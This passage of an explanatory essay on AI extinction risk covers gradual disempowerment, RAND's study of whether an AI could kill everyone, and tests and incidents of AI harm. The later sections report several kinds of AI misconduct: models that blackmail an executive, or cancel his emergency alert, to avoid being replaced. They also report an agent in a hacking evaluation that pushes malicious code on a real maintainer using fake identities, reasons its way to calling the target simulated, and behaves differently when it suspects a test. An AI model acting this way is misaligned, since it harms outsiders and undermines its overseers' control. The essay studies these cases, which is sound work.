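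The story illustrates unintended extinction, but the killing of the protesters is deliberate. Levin objected to Greenblatt that people would fight back and so become targets, and this happens here on a small scale. Most of the deaths are still a by-product of how the machines use the land.

### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a general mechanism that could lead to such an outcome. It observes that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But it argues that a more important reason is that these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate them and avoid enraging them. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay turn those workers into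 customers. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever lived without it.

AI could end the dependence of economies, states and cultures on people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to other ones, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, which would leave people few other tasks to move to. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that insists on human decisions loses business to firms that don't, and a state that insists on them falls behind its rivals. Governments would then get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits, and their police and armies would contain fewer people who might refuse an order. Culture would also lose a safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers has tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems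 create and spread could outlive its human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the remedy were for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state would live on its payments, so the state would gain power over them just as it lost its main reason to listen to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post from February 2025, Kulveit compares such remedies to a shell game. People who see the economic problem expect the state to solve it, those who see the political problem expect culture to, and so on, although the same loss of dependence on people weakens all three.

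The paper separates two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. Only absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, is a step towards extinction.

### Breakdown instead of replacement

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and enormous, like a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

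Her "perfect storm" example is set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, hackers can get into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left so little trust that governments can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

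Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that thrives without people, whereas Kasirzadeh imagines one that collapses. The difference affects who might survive. AI systems need electricity and factories, so a general collapse would probably stop most of them too, and any human survivors would have a ruined planet without competitors. A thriving machine economy could keep taking land from the people who remained.

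Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region quickly disrupts the rest, as happened in the COVID-19 pandemic. But the world economy recovered from the pandemic, and her answer is a better argument for collapse without recovery than for extinction. Her definition of existential risk includes both.

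### Evidence that people are losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received a steady 60% or so of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. These figures, which they gathered in 2024, show that the economy still relied heavily on people and give no sign that AI had begun to replace them.

Such figures might not give much warning, however. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If this is right, healthy wages could precede a collapse, so they don't count as evidence for or against the theory.

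The best historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s that such governments face less pressure to give people a say and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This supports the claim that people lose influence when a state stops needing their work. It doesn't suggest that they starve, since the Gulf's oil monarchies spend generously on their citizens' schooling and health care. Even the harshest rentier state also needs people to run its offices and guard its rulers, so history offers no example of a state that could run without human workers.

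A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that those who do contribute care about relatives who can't, but added that societies have often used genocide or eugenics against people they considered a burden. Relatives can protect people who don't contribute only as long as those relatives still have money or power.

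There is also some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few who sent such messages regretted it afterwards, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

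Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the theory well, because it gives a company that trains its models on user approval an incentive to encourage dependence that some users will regret. But people relying too much on a chatbot is very different from a population losing control of its government.

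### From powerlessness to death

The claim that losing influence would lead to extinction has much less support. Kulveit and colleagues spend most of their paper on lost influence and only a few sentences on extinction. They consider extinction plausible because "human flourishing requires substantial resources in global terms" (from *Position*, a conference version of the paper), but bare survival requires far fewer resources than flourishing.

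Others move just as quickly from disempowerment to extinction. thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes straight from AI displacing workers to people who can't afford what they need to live. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with the last people most likely dying in the 2040s. That is at least five times the risk that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave for extinction from AI by any route.

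The most concrete mechanism is competition for land and energy. Suppose, as an illustration, that machines make the economy a thousand times larger while people's share of all spending falls from nearly 100% to 1%. People as a group are then about ten times richer than before. But if every buyer spends the same fraction of its income on land, people can rent only 1% of the land, whereas crops now cover about 10%. People would give up other things to buy food, and better farming might need less land, so they would not necessarily starve. But growing wealth doesn't guarantee enough food if machines compete for the same scarce resources.

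The example assumes that machines spend money for themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary on the paper, objects that people will own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all their income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result would be extreme inequality among people, but at least the owners would have enough to eat. Kulveit answered in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can own an income in name without controlling it. Britain's tax office, for instance, still collects revenue in the king's name. This supports his point about control, but it doesn't show that people who lose control would starve, since British kings did not go hungry when they lost their power.

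Greenblatt and Christiano's argument that a slight preference for human survival would save people is harder to apply here, because no single AI controls the resources. Somebody has to pay for the farmland, and competitors who don't pay will grow faster. But a law protecting a small amount of land would be enough. Extinction therefore requires that, over many years, no government, owner or AI system protects any land that people could live on. The critical commentary imagines this happening through decades of cultural change in which people come to believe that AI ought to replace them, but finds it hard to believe that people wouldn't see their deaths coming and try to prevent them.

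A market also has little power over people who grow their own food and buy almost nothing. To eliminate them, the machine economy would have to poison the whole planet or take their land by force, and killing those who refused to leave would be deliberate. When a commenter on Kulveit's post asked a defender of the theory whether all humans would die, the defender replied that a few would probably survive, in a future that was no longer human.

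### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios omit most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He mainly criticizes the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as economic power leading to political power, but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as job losses that provoke a backlash.

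The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He can imagine open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals". He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to respond differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

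People may also act before the danger arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. With AI, a widespread belief that machines are about to take over might instead lead people to stop them. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any technological one.

His charge is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. Critch and Tsimerman include violent uprisings. Resistance always fails in these scenarios, but none of them gives much evidence that it must fail.

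The historical evidence is mixed. Jedlička admits that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected to Kulveit's royal example, saying that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. This supports Jedlička's view that large transfers of power involve conflict, but the kings lost even though they fought back.

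The timing of resistance probably matters more than its intensity. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most leverage before AI can replace them. If wages rise until shortly before they collapse, most people will have little reason to resist while they still have it. Hollywood writers, however, fought for rules on AI before it could do their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They think people can still intervene, and propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them would fall behind countries that don't. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a government that suppressed the revolt might come out stronger. That outcome is more likely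 if the revolt comes after the police and the army have stopped needing people.

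## RAND's test of whether AI could physically kill everyone

A machine economy that stopped feeding people would probably leave some of them alive, so an extinction scenario also needs a physical means of killing the survivors. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon looked for one in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI, but they couldn't rule it out.

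### The hypothesis

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician doubted that forecasts of extinction, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A scenario in which billions died or civilisation collapsed would not be enough to disprove it. The team also set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

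The RAND researchers worked through scenarios for three dangers that people commonly see as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. This was an analysis on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls it a war game.

One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one might only mean that the team hadn't thought of it. The negative results are therefore more trustworthy when they depend on physical limits, such as the number of warheads in the world, than when they depend on what the team could imagine an AI doing.

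### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and heat

The nuclear result depends mainly on physical limits. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch them all, it could not target everyone, and it would have too few to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team thought some people would probably survive the resulting nuclear winter.

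RAND also considered how an AI might start such a war. A government might give the AI a part in launch decisions, or the AI might deceive the people who make them or break into the control systems. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) quotes the report as saying that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", and adds that this could change if governments build AI into the decision chain. Weaker safeguards would make nuclear war more likely without making the existing weapons more capable of killing everyone.

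Pathogens came closer to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought someone could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way. By then, the people who keep its power stations and data centres running would be dying too. RAND could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction this way, but did not rule it out.

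In the last scenario, an AI deliberately heats the planet with industrially made gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. In Vermeer's judgement, enough of them would leave no habitable place on earth. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. The gases would also stay in the air for centuries, so anyone in a sealed shelter would have to keep it working for many generations. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also says it is unclear what AI would contribute, since people could in principle do the same without it.

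Each plan faces a different obstacle. A nuclear war leaves survivors even if everything goes as the AI intends. A pandemic also leaves survivors unless the AI outlasts the collapse and goes after them. The gases might kill everyone, but people would have a long time to notice and stop their production, so that plan depends more on people failing to respond than on the AI finding survivors.

In October 2026, a large commission of health experts took a darker view of nuclear war than RAND did. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission assessed 17 threats for *The Lancet*, a medical journal. It gave malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine "extinction potential" before 2100, though at low probability. This contradicts RAND less than it seems to, because Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "probably" not kill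 everyone, which leaves room for a low-probability exception. The commission's "malicious AI" also includes people who use AI to make biological weapons, so its rating doesn't show what an AI could do by itself.

### What the AI would need

RAND lists four capabilities, and Vermeer says that an AI without all of them would fail:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
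3. It would need to survive and operate without people to maintain it.
4. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.

The objective can be a means to another goal, as it is for Consensus-1 in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already building more autonomous systems and have seen signs of scheming and deception.

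An AI's ability to operate without people is the requirement that most clearly separates extinction from a lesser catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a comparison of arguments about AI risk, describes one optimist's argument that this requirement makes extinction by AI impossible for now. The optimist argues that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself without human infrastructure. If such an AI caused civilisation to collapse, it would stop running and some people would survive.

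That is a good argument against a hasty AI. But a superintelligence would presumably see the problem and could wait until machines could run the power stations and repair one another, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Its dependence on people would then only delay extinction, though the delay would still be valuable because it would give people time to discover what the AI is doing.

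### Counting the survivors

Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. With eight billion people in the world,

survivors = 8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this disease would leave far more than enough. Each additional nine in the percentage cuts the number of survivors by nine-tenths.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
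|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

To leave fewer than 4,000 people, an attack would have to kill all but one person in two million.

The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If it reaches a share r of the population and kills a share d of those it reaches, then

survivors = 8,000,000,000 × (1 − r × d)

A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave eight million people alive. Making it deadlier would not reduce that number, which is why dispersal matters so much.

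Adaptation makes the last survivors harder to kill than the first victims. A plague spreads through contact, so the people it misses are mostly those who rarely meet others or have learned to stay away from them. Whatever killed the first seven billion is poorly suited to killing the rest, so the attacker needs new methods for scattered people who now know about the danger, and must apply them while the industry that supported the first attack collapses.

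Surviving the first year does not guarantee long-term survival, however. If the 800,000 owed their lives to chance or natural immunity, a city of ten million would have about 1,000 of them and a town of ten thousand would have one. Many might never find a group large enough to last. The RAND report warns that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that the earth has already seen cataclysms that might wipe out humanity if they happened now. Smaller ones would presumably kill off the few survivors if they had no medicine or stored food.

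An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single method had to kill nearly everyone. RAND says a capable attacker might well do this, so its separate verdicts on each method are somewhat too reassuring. The minimum number of survivors needed to avoid extinction is also uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who can no longer have children are not yet extinct, and that inferring extinction from that condition requires explicit biological assumptions. Vermeer's figure of a few thousand survivors is an assumption of this kind, and the true minimum would depend on who survived and where.

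### An AI that has already won

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw public attention to such dangers, replied to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI would not need to start by killing everyone, because conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending the post adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years.

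Rotterdam shows how few deaths a transfer of control can require. But people who expected to be exterminated would have more reason to fight on than the Dutch army did. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still at war with Germany, whereas an AI that controlled the whole world would have no such enemies.

Taking control of humanity also requires less of an AI than killing everyone does. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities overlap with RAND's second and fourth requirements. The list does not include the ability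 to run without human maintainers, and an AI in control could order people to maintain it until it had replacements for them.

A reader of the Observatory's post objected that it unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques of extinction, and losing control of AI doesn't make nuclear weapons any more effective. That is true of existing weapons, but an AI in charge of the world's industry could build more or use something else. Dispersal would also protect people less, because the AI could spend centuries searching even the islands that would be good refuges from a plague. It would no longer have to hide, and it would have time to become independent of humans.

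RAND's result therefore holds for an AI that has to kill everyone while people can still stop it, but not for one that has already taken lasting control. Vermeer's general statement that it will be very hard for AI to get rid of humanity is too broad. The Observatory's conclusion is weaker than its title, though, because it depends on assuming both that an AI can take control and that it would still want everyone dead.

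That last assumption is hardest to defend for a dominant AI, which would be best able to carry out the killing but has the least to fear from people. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, but such an AI would face all the obstacles that RAND describes. His guess of about 25% covers any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so it already allows for an AI that acts slowly.

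The Observatory also complains that RAND examined only three means, although a superintelligence might find others. That is a fair reason to treat the list as incomplete, but it doesn't show how likely it is that another means exists. One commenter replied that the Observatory should at least have offered an example.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its expected benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful heat-trapping gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. The Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. The study can't settle this dispute, which is about how much risk the benefits justify, but most of Vermeer's measures would also help against human attackers.

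### Deaths that nobody intends

In Scientific American, Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. In the nuclear and pathogen scenarios, somebody would have to pursue the survivors. In the geoengineering scenario, the AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort from people who would otherwise stop it. These reasons are sound for an AI that faces a functioning human society, but RAND did not directly test scenarios in which people have already lost the power to stop an AI and then die as a side effect of what it does.

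Indifferent elimination is harder than deliberate elimination in one respect. An indifferent AI wouldn't look for survivors, so its activities would have to make every refuge uninhabitable. RAND's result on ordinary climate change shows how difficult that would be, since even much faster warming would leave people somewhere to go. An economy that took nine-tenths of the world's farmland would starve billions without killing everyone.

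Extinction through a machine economy is easier in another respect, because the AI needs neither to aim for extinction nor to hide what it is doing. Critch and Tsimerman point out that preventing omnicide always requires someone with the power to prevent it. People in the machine economy they describe no longer have that power, so factories could openly poison or heat the planet. Only two of RAND's four requirements would remain, control of physical systems and independence from human maintainers.

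The heating scenario therefore supports indifferent extinction more than Vermeer's remark about accidents suggests. If industry can physically make the whole planet uninhabitable, it could kill everyone whether or not anyone intended it. But RAND gives no reason why a machine economy would release such gases on that scale. Greenblatt suggests that unchecked industrial growth might boil the oceans, which would also make the planet uninhabitable, but that would require far more expansion than anything in the RAND study.

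Another optimist in *Why They Disagree* argues that a system that destroys its local environment kills itself before it can spread across the planet. This is less convincing for machines than for animals, because machines don't need crops or clean air. They do need cooling, so a machine economy would have a reason to limit the heat, but the temperatures its computers could tolerate might be far too hot for people.

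## Tests and incidents in which AI systems harmed or were ready to harm people

RAND assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Other researchers have tested whether existing AI systems would harm anyone. In 2026 several companies and a government institute also disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without being told to. This evidence mainly concerns the second link of the chain, a harmful aim or effect.

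### The trapped executive

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 leading models from several companies. Each model worked as an email agent at an invented company and had a harmless goal, such as a vague instruction to "serve American interests" (DLA Piper, *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat*, 2025). The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

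In a more extreme version, the executive is stuck in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen will soon kill him. An automatic alert calls the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. Most of the models given this choice cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

Cancelling the alert is deliberate killing, because the model's plan fails if the executive survives and goes ahead with the replacement. The killing also looks like a means to an end. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the models acted harmfully to achieve their goals or to stay in operation. When Anthropic's researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, blackmail almost disappeared, which would not have happened if the models had been acting out of a general dislike of people.

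Anthropic itself called the lethal test extremely contrived. The researchers had removed the acceptable options, so a model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They had also put the affair, the replacement and the danger together in a short file of emails, which made each detail seem significant. The setup resembles the plot of a thriller, and language models are trained on many thrillers, so the model may have been completing a predictable story rather than defending itself.

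One result counts against the simplest form of this objection, that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before it acted, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A model that was just playing along should have blackmailed him more often when it concluded that it was in a test. But the model could still have been role-playing, since a character in a thriller would also believe that the events were real. Whether it was role-playing matters less than it seems to, because an agent that cancels a real ambulance call can kill someone even if it is playing a part.

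Newer models do much better on the same test. Anthropic has reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, resorts to blackmail in it. But the scenario has been public for well over a year, so developers can train on similar situations and models can recognise it. A good result now is weak evidence of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar dilemma.

### Bad advice and a hostile character

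Hostile answers do appear in experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers to a selection of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

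*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. So the security holes can't be the whole cause. The model seems to have learned that the answers worked against the person asking.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same result from training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Rewarding a model for inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning also produced the effect. This is surprising because a reward is just a number, with no examples of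 malice for the model to copy.

Wang and colleagues think the malice came from one of the many characters the models had already learned to imitate from human writing. If training rewards bad advice, a model could learn each piece separately or shift towards a character who would give all of it. The shift is a simpler change, and it affects answers on every subject.

They tested this by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split the activity into about 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. When they artificially strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, that model became misaligned too. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, much of the misalignment went away. Some models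 that reasoned in writing before answering described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". Being able to increase and reduce misalignment by adjusting this feature is strong evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show whether stories about evil machines helped to form the persona.

Malice appeared here after training on faulty code or bad car advice that never mentioned hatred of people, whereas Eden thought that malice in a machine would have to appear from nothing. Of all the evidence from real systems, this comes closest to the hostile machine of fiction.

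However, the scores exaggerate the hostility, because Wang and colleagues also counted illegal or unethical suggestions as misaligned, and only three of their 44 test questions asked what the model thought of humans. The models were also just answering questions, so the results don't show whether the character would shape how an agent with tools behaves during a long task.

The effect is also fragile. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 examples of good answers to remove it from the model they had trained on insecure code. They also found that training on bad answers written by people, instead of by a model, caused broad misalignment only under special conditions. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a paper on tools for reading a model's internal activity, trained six small models on reckless or harmful advice, and only one became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. Ordinary conversations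 in the training mix seem to have protected the others. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of reckless advice in a prompt, without any training, and found that the effect depended on whether the prompt presented them as a text to continue, which suggests that the model adopts a character it can also drop.

### An attack on people outside the test

The most serious documented case with real targets happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.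 The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the test network was downloading software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose to attack a project there whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code safely and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change. Mythos 5 was still pressing when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce. AISI has found no resulting harm.

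Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task. It showed no hatred of the maintainer, and nobody was threatening to replace it. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", and the comparison fits, because a genie grants a wish without regard for the consequences. Mythos 5's deception was deliberate, since its plan depended on fooling the maintainer. But the plan didn't require any damage to the project's other users, which would have been a side effect, as in indifferent elimination.

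Faulty instructions explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, they mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with this error. A nearly impossible task probably makes an agent more likely to use methods it would otherwise avoid. But UK AISI says that agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

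### What happened when the model knew its target was real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts and may not have been willing to hurt anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a technical report from AISI, tested that possibility.

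When a run becomes too long for a model to handle at once, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue 25 times from each version of the summary, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt a real person.

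With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task, but it still carried on with the attack in every run with all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the instruction ever failed. But the instruction worked in the other 22 runs, while the facts about the victim had made no difference, which suggests that in this situation the model was far more sensitive to a rule than to the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

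Anthropic's own replays seem at first to conflict with AISI's result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run. That fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the reasoning the model had already written. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, or 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum. Timing can reconcile the two sets of results, since AISI made its edits when the model was already about to submit the code. It may also matter that Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI added facts that the model had to draw a conclusion from.

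Mythos 5 used invalid arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument for this conclusion and looked for them in the answers of several models. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, though it had come out in June 2026. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let it continue the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions when these helped them finish their work, but they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this. They also warn that such reasoning could make harmful behaviour harder for monitors to catch.

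The statement that an attack would cause harm came from a separate conversation, so it doesn't show that the attacking model knew it was hurting someone and didn't care. That model may never have considered the harm. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in 11 to 57% of the runs that continued the attack. An agent can be indifferent to people in the sense that matters here without holding any opinion about them, because it makes little difference to the victim whether the agent dismissed the harm or never considered it.

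The model's belief that its target was simulated is not reassuring, because an agent that behaves well only when it believes the world is real will sometimes mistake real work for a simulation and behave badly. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which models appeared to believe they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work.

### Other models, and models that suspect a test

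AISI then built 100 simulated hacking tasks to test whether the incident was specific to one run. In each task, AISI told the model what it was allowed to attack, and an outside party offered a tempting way around the problem.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
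| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Low rates of harm in weak systems therefore don't necessarily indicate safety.

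The improvement in Anthropic's later models is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays the newer models began the attack between 0 and 13% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behave well because they notice they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs in the simulated tasks, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often.

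A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, if it thinks researchers are checking its alignment, or worse, if it thinks its surroundings are fake and there is no victim. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real outsider, although the attacks broke the rules of the task either way. Both doubts apply less to the results for Mythos 5, and its conduct on the real internet is the best reason to take those results seriously.

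### Incidents at the companies

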